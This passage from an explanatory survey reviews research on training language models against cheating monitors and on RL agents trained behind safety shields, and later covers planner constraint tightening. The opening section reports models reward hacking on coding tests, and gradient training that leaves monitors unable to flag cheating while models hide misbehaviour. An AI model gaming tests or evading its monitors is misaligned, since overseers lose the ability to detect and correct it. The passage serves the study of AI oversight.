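With gradients, the main monitor kept cheating low for about 300 steps and then failed in all three runs. Cheating was still near zero at the end in only two of twelve gradient runs with four monitors.

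Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran the 553 test responses through the trained models to check whether the frozen monitors still detected the cheating. In models trained with the verdict as a reward, the monitors flagged nearly all of it, with few false alarms. In models trained with gradients, the monitors flagged nothing in any run, including the two where the model had not taken up cheating.

The monitors kept some of their ability to distinguish cheating from honest text. In the gradient runs with the main monitor, a randomly chosen piece of cheating text still scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of honest text more than 99% of the time, but the scores had shifted so that cheating no longer crossed the alarm threshold. This shift would be expected, because the penalty applied only to text scoring above a cut-off. The penalty did not push scores any lower than that, so cheating text may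 have ended up just under the cut-off. The published results don't report how far under it the text scored, but a lower alarm threshold might have restored the alarms.

### Why the route matters

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out the difference between the routes as a formula. Let t be the monitor's score for an output y, ρ(t) the penalty for that score, and π(y) the probability that the model produces y. For a single output, the gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

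E[ρ(t) · ∇ log π(y)] + E[ρ′(t) · ∇t]

The first part changes how often the model produces each output, and the second changes the score a given output receives, even if the model produces it just as often. Using the verdict as a reward includes only the first part, while passing gradients through the monitor adds the second.

For example, if a model cheats with probability p and each instance incurs a penalty ρ, the average penalty is pρ. Training can halve it by halving either p or ρ. Cheating also earns task reward, and only halving p gives up some of that reward. The second part of the gradient gives the direction that lowers ρ.

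Even with this part removed, the monitor's input keeps changing, because a probe reads the generator's activations and training still adjusts the generator for other reasons. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model solves this, because the score then depends only on the text.

Fel and colleagues tested the routes on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file the model had been told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version of the penalty suppressed this, with or without gradients, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. But when they passed gradients through the original probe, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without gradients, its accuracy was still 87% to 90%.

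The gradient route can therefore remove the behaviour and still ruin the monitor. These runs lasted only 150 updates, though, and longer training on the puzzle might have brought the cheating back, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main monitor also held up at first, for a few hundred steps.

The pattern was similar when Fel and colleagues trained two models to stop answering harmful requests. At first, the probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one 87% of the time. This fell to between 58% and 64% within 50 updates when the probe supplied gradients, but stayed at 84% to 86% when it supplied only a reward. After 400 updates with gradients, one model's original probe scored harmful answers below safe ones most of the time.

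Training with rewards also had drawbacks. The models trained with scores from a frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the models trained with gradients. With much longer training, the reward-trained models' answers turned into moralizing passages and repeated refusals, even though the monitor still worked.

In both experiments, a new probe fitted to the trained model's activations recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Developers can therefore often repair a monitor if they notice the damage and have labelled examples to retrain it on. Fel and colleagues work for Goodfire, a company that promotes training of this kind, but their results on the two routes agree with those of Ustaomeroglu and Qu.

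*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports that under ordinary training, 95.9% of the coding solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. The share fell to 4.0% when the researchers subtracted a multiple of the monitor's score from the reward. The monitor also remained accurate on outputs the model wrote during training, which is a harder test than recognizing a fixed set of old responses. In related runs with a smaller model, the share of attempts that passed hidden tests without cheating rose from 3–6% to 16–17%, so the penalty increased real success as well as removing flags.

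Wong and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly, because their probes deteriorated under ordinary penalties even though no gradients passed through them. One possible explanation is that training puts pressure on a monitor only while it keeps flagging the model's outputs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor was accurate enough to prevent cheating from becoming established, so there were few flags for training to remove. Wong and colleagues' probe missed half of the hacks, so hacking spread and the model continued to be penalized. The run with no hacking also fits, because false alarms triggered the penalties there. But the models, tasks and monitors all differed, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

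### Whether developers keep monitors out of the reward

Developers commonly reward models for outputs that pass a safety filter, as the Qwen and OpenAI examples showed. Some also base rewards on a model's internal activations. Goodfire has trained a model to correct or retract made-up facts, using rewards from two probes that grade its corrections and retractions.

Developers are more cautious about penalizing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing flagged reasoning can lead a model to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading this reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it disclosed in its 2026 post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had graded the reasoning of some models by mistake. The company found no clear loss in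 its ability to monitor them, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this grading would make the reasoning less informative.

Anthropic has reported similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* welcomes the disclosure but argues that such mistakes make a company's safety assessments less trustworthy. A policy of keeping a monitor out of the reward only helps if the training code implements it.

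The main argument for keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward is that the reasoning can then show things that training discourages in the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument, but notes that training still changes the reasoning indirectly by rewarding the answers it leads to. Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, goes further and says that developers should never train on what they use to detect misbehaviour. Developers who do so may fix a visible problem but lose the evidence of a worse one later.

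The argument for training on a monitor's verdicts is that they contain useful information about what developers want. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using more of these signals in training, but accepts that they also select to some extent for misbehaviour the monitor can't see. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* supports research on rewards based on a system's internal state, and points out that human feelings seem to respond to beliefs as well as to direct perception. But it agrees with critics that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models.

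The experiments do not support either side's strongest claims. Penalties from an accurate monitor removed most of the cheating in several settings and left the monitor working, which is evidence against a complete ban on such penalties. But the gradient runs, and the run in which a probe's hit rate fell to 48% without any hacking, show that a monitor could stop working without developers seeing anything wrong in the outputs.

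Training can weaken a second monitor even when it is kept out of the reward. In the runs where Wong and colleagues' judge lost 43% of its accuracy, they also tested three other judges that had played no part in training, and the accuracy of those judges had fallen by 30% to 34%.

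## Reinforcement learning agents trained behind a shield

A monitor that only adjusts the reward responds after a bad output has already happened. That may be unacceptable for a robot or a vehicle, so developers often train such agents behind a shield, which blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. Depending on how the shield replaces a blocked action, the action taken can lie exactly on the edge of what the shield allows, and the agent may never learn to stay within that limit on its own.

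### How a shield decides what to block

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a formal statement of the safety rules and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. Before training, an algorithm finds the set of situations from which the agent can avoid every future violation, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield then blocks only actions that could lead out of this safe set. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has room to stop.

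One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can close. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An agent that always filled the tank as far as it could would therefore reach the shield's limit well before the tank's capacity.

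A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or it can let the agent propose any action and override the unsafe ones. The second arrangement works with an agent that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When the environment is partly random, the shield needs a risk threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above the threshold. If every action is above it, the shield allows only the least risky ones. In one of their test environments, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava it has to stay. A threshold of 0.001 leaves more margin than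 one of 0.01.

### What happens to a forbidden action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by how they change the agent's actions:

- Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that may have nothing to do with it, such as a random safe action or a failsafe one like braking.
- Projection swaps an unsafe proposal for the closest safe action.
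- Masking removes the unsafe actions beforehand, so the agent can only choose safe ones.

All three rely on a check that may raise false alarms but must catch every unsafe action. It can catch them all only if its model covers everything the real system might do.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent when the shield overrides its proposed action. The developer can punish the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward the substitute action earned. With the second option, the best policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

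The choice of learning algorithm matters too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's choices, have to record the proposed action with the consequences of the executed one. The algorithm therefore learns as if the unsafe proposal had produced the safe result. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from other policies' behaviour, can record the executed action and treat the shield as an expert to copy.

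### Why projection puts actions on the edge

Suppose an action consists of two numbers, such as the forces on two motors. Each can be anywhere from −2 to 2, but the action is safe only if both are between −1 and 1. The safe actions then form a square inside the larger square of all possible actions.

Projection turns the proposals (1.2, 0.5) and (1.9, 0.5) both into (1, 0.5). If both numbers are above 1, the result is always the corner (1, 1). Every unsafe proposal ends up on the boundary of the small square, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. If an untrained agent proposes actions uniformly at random, three quarters of them are unsafe, so three quarters of its executed actions lie on the boundary. A quarter of all its executed actions are at one of the four corners.

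This is the clearest case of outputs gathering at the edge, and it happens even without training because the shield puts them there.

Projection also weakens the learning signal. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study agents trained in simulators that can pass gradients from the reward back to the action. With projection, this gradient has to pass through the shield. In the example, lowering the first number from 1.9 to 1.8 doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The agent can still learn to adjust the second number, but at a corner it gets no gradient in either direction. An agent that chooses only one number gets no gradient at all whenever its proposal is unsafe, and can get stuck there.

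To restore the signal, Walter and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The penalty pulls unsafe proposals back towards the safe set, but it is zero everywhere inside the set, including on its edge, so it does not push them further in.

### Ray masks

A ray mask shrinks the whole range of possible actions towards the centre of the safe set, which keeps different proposals different. In the example, the linear version halves both numbers, so (1.2, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.25) and (1.9, 0.5) becomes (0.95, 0.25). The gradient shrinks but doesn't disappear. The drawback is that the mask also changes proposals that were already safe, so (0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.4, 0.2).

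Walter and colleagues also designed a hyperbolic version that changes safe proposals less and sends most unsafe ones close to the boundary. The table shows how far from the small square's boundary the untrained agent's executed actions would land under each method.

| Method | Exactly on the boundary | On it or within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 75% | 80% |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 0% | 56% |
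| Linear ray mask | 0% | 19% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0% | 19% |
| Replacement with the action (0, 0) | 0% | 5% |

Replacing every unsafe action the agent proposes with (0, 0) keeps its actions furthest from the boundary, but it also makes the agent stop each time, which is the physical equivalent of a refusal.

Training can undo much of this difference. If the reward is highest just outside the safe set, an agent behind a linear ray mask can learn to propose (2, 0.5), which the mask maps to (1, 0.25), on the boundary. The mask removes the crowding that projection creates automatically, but actions can still crowd the boundary when the reward rises towards it.

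Walter and colleagues compared projection and the linear ray mask on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor drone, and running a household's battery and heat pump cheaply. They used three learning algorithms with ten runs each. SHAC uses gradients from the simulator, while SAC and PPO learn only from sampled rewards. The table gives average returns, excluding runs that never converged. Values closer to zero are better.

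| Task | Algorithm | No shield | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
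| Energy | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

The ray mask did better than projection in five of the nine comparisons, worse in three and the same in one, so it's hard to draw a general rule. Its worst result was on the energy task with PPO, where its return was more than a hundred times worse than projection's. Walter and colleagues blame the weakened learning signal along the direction in which the mask shrinks actions.

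The stuck runs are slightly more informative. On the pendulum task, where an action is a single number, two of SHAC's ten runs never converged with projection, while all of them converged with the ray mask. Adding the squared-distance penalty to projection reduced the number of stuck runs to one, the same as training without a shield. The theory predicts this pattern, but since one run got stuck even without a shield, the numbers are too small to confirm it.

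On the pendulum task, projection made training four to five times slower, and the ray mask made it seven to ten times slower.

### Why an agent can come to rely on its shield

An agent behind a projecting shield can earn more reward by proposing unsafe actions. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for every unit an action moves towards the edge of the safe set, and the agent's proposals scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shield moves any action beyond the edge back onto it. If the agent aims exactly at the edge, half of its proposals fall short, and its average reward is 0.04 lower than if it hit the edge every time. If it aims 0.2 beyond the edge, its average reward is less than 0.001 lower.

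Aiming too far is the better strategy because the shield removes the scatter. Every executed action is then safe, but only because the shield overrides the 98% of the agent's proposals that would be unsafe.

Developers can see how much an agent relies on its shield by switching the shield off. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) did this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The game is a tie if the snakes' heads collide. At each crossing, the shield estimates the risk of a collision in the next few moves and blocks corridors where that risk is too high.

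One agent trained without a shield, and one trained with a shield that blocked any corridor with a risk above 1%. Two more trained behind "informed shields", which also assign a reward of −100 to every blocked action, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. One informed shield used the same 1% threshold, and the other blocked only risks above 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one that blocked risks above 1%. The results below are for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks to cut off the opponent.

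| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Wins lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| 1% shield, −100 penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| 50% shield, −100 penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

Without the shield, all three agents that trained behind one did worse than the agent that never had one. The penalty helped, but even the stricter informed shield closed only about half of the gap.

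Könighofer and colleagues show the number of collisions only as curves, so the table doesn't give it directly, but the number of wins sets an upper limit. Without a shield, at most 130 of the first agent's games can have ended in a collision, compared with 302, 224 and 259 for the other three. The true numbers are probably lower, since an agent can also lose because its opponent eats its apples first. With the strict shield on, no agent lost through a collision, so the last column roughly estimates how many wins each agent lost to collisions. The plotted curves also show the fewest collisions for the agent trained without a shield.

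The results were similar for more cautious agents that received no reward for cutting off the opponent. The strict informed shield clearly reduced their collisions, but unshielded training still produced the safest agent.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, not to the move that caused one. Lack of experience might also matter, because a shielded agent rarely sees the dangerous positions just beyond the shield's limit and so gets little practice at escaping them. Once the shield is removed, a single mistake can put the agent in a position unlike any it met in training.

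Gradually removing the shield during training would give the agent some of this practice. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention earlier methods that try to do this, but keep their own filter on throughout because they care about how the agent and filter perform together. Phasing out a shield also brings back some of the risk it was there to prevent, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road.

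### How large an override penalty has to be

The Snake agents relied on their shields despite a penalty as large as the one for losing a game. The simple model of an agent aiming at an edge shows why the size and form of the penalty matter. The table gives the target that earns the most on average when the model includes a fixed penalty for each override.

| Penalty per override | Best target | Proposals overridden |
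|---|---|---|
| 0 | As far beyond the edge as possible | Nearly all |
| 0.1 | 0.03 beyond the edge | 62% |
| 1 | 0.17 inside the edge | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.27 inside the edge | 0.3% |

With a small penalty, the agent still learns to choose actions beyond the edge, while a larger penalty favors keeping a margin. The margin would shrink to zero if the agent had perfect control, as with the scattered filter scores earlier.

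A penalty on the squared size of the correction discourages proposals far beyond the edge but does little to create a margin inside it, because it barely penalizes small oversteps. With a weight of 1, the best target is 0.09 beyond the edge, and the shield overrides 80% of proposals. With a weight of 10, the best target is just inside the edge, but the shield still overrides about 41%.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether override penalties improve performance. Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three methods kept the agents safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for each override improved training further. Replacement may have beaten projection because projection gives a weaker learning signal, but other differences between the methods could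 also explain the result.

Alshiekh and colleagues found a case where penalizing an agent for overridden actions made it perform worse. A robot had to visit two regions of a small grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Some versions of the agent proposed one action at a time, while others ranked three and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the version with ranked actions and no penalties found the best route. The versions with penalties learned a worse one. If the best route runs close to walls, random exploration will trigger overrides there, and the penalties will make the agent undervalue the whole route.

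Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the effect on a small quadrotor, both in simulation and in the real world. They changed ordinary training in three ways. The filter corrected unsafe actions during training, each new attempt started from a state that the filter could keep safe, and the reward included a penalty for corrections:

reward − α · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

Of the penalties tested, including a fixed one, the squared penalty worked best in the experiments. Compared with adding the filter only after training, the changes made learning faster, eliminated violations during training and improved the final performance of the drone and filter together.

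The changes also reduced chattering, in which a controller keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure this by squaring the rate of change of the control inputs at each step, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An input that switches between 0 and 1 every tenth of a second for ten steps scores about 32, while one that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over the same second scores about 3. In a flight test on the real drone, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was switched on, while one trained with the filter and α = 1 flew more smoothly.

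They argue that, in theory, the best policy under this penalty never triggers a correction, because it could propose the corrected action itself and avoid the penalty. That is true of an agent with perfect control, but the calculation above suggests that if an agent's proposals scatter, corrections could remain common unless α is large. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also caution that an agent's proposals are not guaranteed to be safe in practice, and that it may come to depend on the filter.

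### Penalizing what would have happened

The size of a correction can be a poor measure of the danger it averted. A slight change in steering matters much more at high speed near a wall than in an empty car park. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Learn With Imagination*, 2023) therefore use a simulator to work out how unsafe the next state would have been if the agent had taken its uncorrected action. They subtract the same measure for the corrected action and call the difference the imaginary cost. Their method, S-3PO, trains the agent to maximize reward while keeping the largest imaginary cost in each episode at or below zero on average.

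Sun and colleagues' tests included simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The filter stayed on during training, and no violations occurred. After each round of training, they ran the agent for 10,000 steps without the filter. The agent's average cost from violations in these runs fell to nearly zero, and the filter's interventions during training also became very rare. A comparison agent with the same filter but no imaginary cost still needed frequent corrections. In one environment, the imaginary cost also led to fewer violations than a penalty on the size of the correction.

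This is good evidence that training behind a shield doesn't always make an agent dependent on it. The more informative penalty could explain the difference from the Snake result, but the tasks are also quite different. Sun and colleagues' robots faced obstacles in a simulator with predictable physics, which the filter could query exactly, while the Snake agent faced an opponent that moved unpredictably.

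Sun and colleagues prove that if an agent starts in a safe state and its imaginary cost never rises above zero, it will never break the safety rules when run without the filter. Their training method controls the cost only on average, though, so the proof doesn't rule out occasional violations. It also doesn't require the agent to keep a margin, because an agent whose actions always stop exactly at the filter's limit has an imaginary cost of zero, the same as one that stays far from it.

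### When a shield costs no performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained behind a perfect shield can learn to get as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules, even if the agent has no information about the shield. Many researchers have assumed that a shield limits how well an agent can eventually perform, but this result shows that it doesn't have to.

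They call a shield perfect if it meets two conditions. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps the system in the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. And if the proposed action is already safe in this sense, the shield leaves it alone. The proof also assumes that:

- every training episode starts inside this safe set
- the environment, the rewards and the shield don't change over time
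- rewards are bounded
- the learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind, which usually requires enough exploration
- the same shield stays on after training

The main step of the proof compares two ways of calculating the value of a state s. Write f(s, a) for the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes a. The value V(s) of a state is the reward for the best action plus the expected value of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ below 1. For an agent behind the shield, this is

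V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, f(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows f(s, a). For an agent that may only take safe actions, it is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

A perfect shield turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Therefore, as a ranges over all proposals, f(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions. Both maximums are over the same actions, so the two equations have the same solution. A policy that comes within ε of the best return behind the shield also comes within ε of the best safe return.

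The theorem covers the actions the shield executes, not those the agent proposes. In the example with the two squares, an agent that proposes (1, 0.5) and one that proposes (1.9, 0.5) both execute (1, 0.5) and earn the same reward. If (1, 0.5) is the best safe action, both agents are optimal, although the second would be unsafe without its shield. The theorem is therefore compatible with the Snake results. With the strict shield on, the four Snake agents won between 906 and 925 games, so how they had trained made little difference.

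The theorem is also consistent with the stuck runs that Walter and colleagues observed, because it guarantees the best safe return only for an algorithm that converges. If projection removes the gradient that an algorithm needs, the algorithm may not find the best policy, even though that policy still exists.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car on two tasks: reaching a goal without touching pillars or walls, and driving quickly around a circle inside a square of walls. The more careful of their two approximate shields simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of emergency behaviour, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop safely. Across five runs on each task, this shield allowed no violations during training. The agents' returns matched those of two unshielded methods on the first task and exceeded them on the second.

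The other shield used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a shield. Its returns were about as good as those of the unshielded methods on the circle task and at least as good on the other task.

A learned shield like this one can miss unsafe actions. By the reasoning behind the theorem, training finds the best policy among all the actions that pass, so an agent should eventually exploit any misses that earn more reward. The car would have gained little by doing so, because a violation ended the episode and prevented it from earning further reward.

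Even a perfect shield can lead to crowding, because the best safe route may run along the edge of the safe set. Constraint tightening, which enforces a stricter limit than the real one, would keep the agent further from that edge. But it would also block some safe actions, so the theorem would guarantee only the best return within the smaller set. Oh and colleagues included a small margin of this kind in their tests by counting anything closer than 2 centimetres to a wall or pillar as a failure.

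## Planners that run along their constraints

A planner can end up on the edge of its constraints without any training if it looks for the shortest or most efficient plan and something it must avoid is in the way. Engineers usually respond with constraint tightening, and several have measured the resulting loss in performance.

### The shortest path around an obstacle

Suppose a robot starts 5 m to one side of the centre of a round obstacle and has to reach a point 5 m to the other side. The obstacle has a radius of 1 m, and for simplicity the robot is a single point. The shortest path follows a string pulled tight around the obstacle. It runs straight to the edge, follows the edge for 40 cm and then runs straight to the goal. For an obstacle of radius r, its length in metres is

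2 · √(25 − r²) + 2r · arcsin(r/5)

This gives 10.20 m for r = 1 m. If the planner treats the radius as 1.2 m, the path is 10.29 m long, so 0.2 m of clearance adds about 0.9% to the length.

The slope of the formula is 2 · arcsin(r/5), or about 0.4 when r is 1, so the first centimetre of clearance adds about 4 mm to the path. This slope is the Lagrange multiplier for the obstacle. Because it is positive, the path must lie exactly on the edge, by complementary slackness.

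Clearance sometimes lengthens the route by more than this. If the shortest route passes through a gap 30 cm wide, a margin of 20 cm on each side closes the gap, and the robot has to take the next-best route, however long that is.

### How a small error becomes a violation

A path that touches an obstacle leaves no room for error on that side. Suppose the robot's actual distance from the obstacle differs from the planned distance by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. With no planned clearance, the robot would hit the obstacle half the time. The last column is for ten obstacles with independent errors.

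| Planned clearance | Hits one obstacle | Hits at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 cm | 2.3% | 21% |
| 20 cm | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A better model doesn't help much if the planner keeps no clearance. Halving the error to 2.5 cm makes the collisions shallower, but the robot still hits each obstacle half the time.

### Errors in the constraints and errors in the dynamics

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of error. Its planner, TierCEM, is a version of the cross-entropy method, which draws many random plans, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. TierCEM first discards plans that break the constraints, starting with the most important one. If some plans satisfy all the constraints, it ranks highest the plans furthest inside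 the lowest-priority one.

In one test, the planner had to reach a goal without hitting a disc or leaving a square workspace. The table shows the closest it came to each boundary, with negative numbers for violations.

| What the planner used | Closest to the goal | Clearance from the disc | Clearance from the workspace edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances and dynamics | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
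| Distances estimated by a neural network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| The same network, trained on only half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact distances plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact distances, but an 80% error in speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

Serious errors in the distances made the planner too cautious, and it never reached the goal. The error in the dynamics was more dangerous. The planner reached the goal but broke constraints in three of five runs, because the robot didn't follow the path on which the planner had correctly checked the constraints.

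The noise may have made the planner cautious because it scores each plan by its worst step. If the noise is independent at each of the eight planned steps and has a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest of the eight errors averages about −0.5. A plan that stays at a constant distance from the disc would therefore appear about half a unit closer than it is.

This result might not hold for a planner that seeks the shortest path. With exact information, TierCEM stayed 0.67 units from the disc, so it had room for moderate errors. A planner that runs along the disc's edge would have no such room, and it would tend to choose plans in which noise made a forbidden shortcut look safe, as in the winner's curse. The half-trained network could also have erred in the other direction and marked part of the disc as safe. One network and five runs are too few to show which direction of error is more common.

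In a second test, the planner had to push a block to a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying in a lane that the obstacle blocked. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues replaced the exact simulator with learned predictions, the planner broke the obstacle rule more often when that rule had higher priority (10.4% of time steps, up from 0.5%), but broke the lane rule less often when that rule had higher priority (3.2%, down from 10.3%). The block ended up further from its target in both cases.

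Momentum makes errors in the dynamics particularly dangerous. A body moving at speed s with maximum deceleration A needs a distance of s²/(2A) to stop. In a further test by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, A was 1.2 and the obstacle was 1.6 units away. At a speed of 1.4, the body needed 0.82 units to stop and avoided the obstacle, but at 2.0 it needed 1.67 units and hit it. A planner that used a speed of 1.4 when the true speed was 2.0 would predict a stop with almost half the distance to spare.

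### Planning against sampled constraints

A planner usually can't check a plan against everything that might happen, but it can check against a random sample of cases. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed the scenario approach, a theory of how often a plan chosen this way will fail in new cases. In predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, each sampled case can be one possible sequence of disturbances, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes.

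For example, suppose an engineer wants the shortest following distance that would have been long enough in all 199 test stops. That distance is the longest of the 199 stopping distances. If the next stop comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so there is a 1/200 chance that it will be the longest and the following distance will be too short.

The general result covers convex problems, in which every point on a straight line between two permitted solutions is also permitted and the cost has no separate local minimum. The planner chooses d numbers to minimize the cost while satisfying N independently sampled constraints. The probability that the solution breaks a new constraint from the same distribution is then, on average, at most

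d/(N + 1)

With 199 samples, the bound is 5% for 10 decision variables and 25% for 50. It rises because a solution with more decision variables can lie on more constraint boundaries at once.

The proof depends on support constraints, which *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) defines as constraints whose removal would allow a better solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. If we draw N + 1 constraints, set one aside at random and solve the problem with the rest, the solution can break the missing constraint only if that constraint is a support constraint of the full problem. At most d of the N + 1 constraints are support constraints, so the chance of setting one of them aside is at most d/(N + 1).

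An average of 5% doesn't rule out an unlucky sample that leads to a much worse plan. Campi and Garatti therefore also bounded the chance that the violation probability exceeds a given level ε:

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For d = 10 and N = 199, the chance that the violation probability exceeds 10% is at most 0.4%.

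*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) explains that both bounds are exact for "fully supported" problems, which always have d support constraints. The following-distance example is fully supported, with d = 1, if ties have zero probability. If a problem has fewer support constraints, the true risk is lower. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) adds that a solution lies exactly on each of its support constraints, so the theory bounds the risk of optimizing right up to the edge of a sample.

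The bound doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Their training problems aren't convex, so the number of parameters no longer limits the number of support constraints. Even if it did, a million parameters and 100,000 samples would give a bound of about 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Training also rarely finds the exact optimum.

Part of the argument holds without convexity. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) covers both kinds of problem, and setting one constraint aside works for any exact optimizer that breaks ties consistently. The average risk is then at most the average number of support constraints divided by N + 1. But a developer would have to find that number, which could mean retraining a network once for each example, with that example left out. The samples must also come from the same distribution as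 later cases, but a generator's outputs change during training.

### Fixed back-offs

The simplest form of constraint tightening subtracts a fixed amount, called a back-off, from the limit. If a reactor must stay below 420 K, the planner might use a limit of 415 K. The plan can still run along the tightened limit, which is 5 K below the real one.

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, measured the effect on two simulated chemical processes. The first grows bacteria that make a blue pigment, with limits on nitrate level and on the ratio of pigment to bacteria. The second is a reactor with limits on temperature and volume. Their controller learns the value of each action and the worst violation that could follow it. It chooses the most valuable action whose predicted violation plus the back-off stays within the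 limit.

They adjusted the back-offs in simulation until the share of runs with a violation reached a target of 1% for the pigment process and 10% for the reactor. They also tested a standard predictive controller that assumed average values for the uncertain quantities.

| Controller | Pigment runs with a violation | Pigment concentration | Reactor runs with a violation | Reactor product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
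| Standard predictive control | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |
| Learned, no back-off | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| Learned, with back-offs | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |

Back-offs nearly eliminated violations in the pigment process and reduced the yield by only 1.8%. In the reactor, they reduced the amount of product by 22%, even though the target was less strict. Pan and colleagues attribute the standard controller's failures to the same cause as in the obstacle example. The controller satisfies its limits only on average, so random variation takes it over them about half the time.

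Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, ran a predictive controller on industrial hardware connected to a simulated reactor. Without back-offs, 96.9% of the runs had no violations. With the back-offs they selected, which included lowering the temperature limit from 117 °C to 115.5 °C, this rose to 99.5%. Control became less accurate, however, because some outputs the operator might request lay outside the tightened limits, and the reactor settled near them instead of reaching them.

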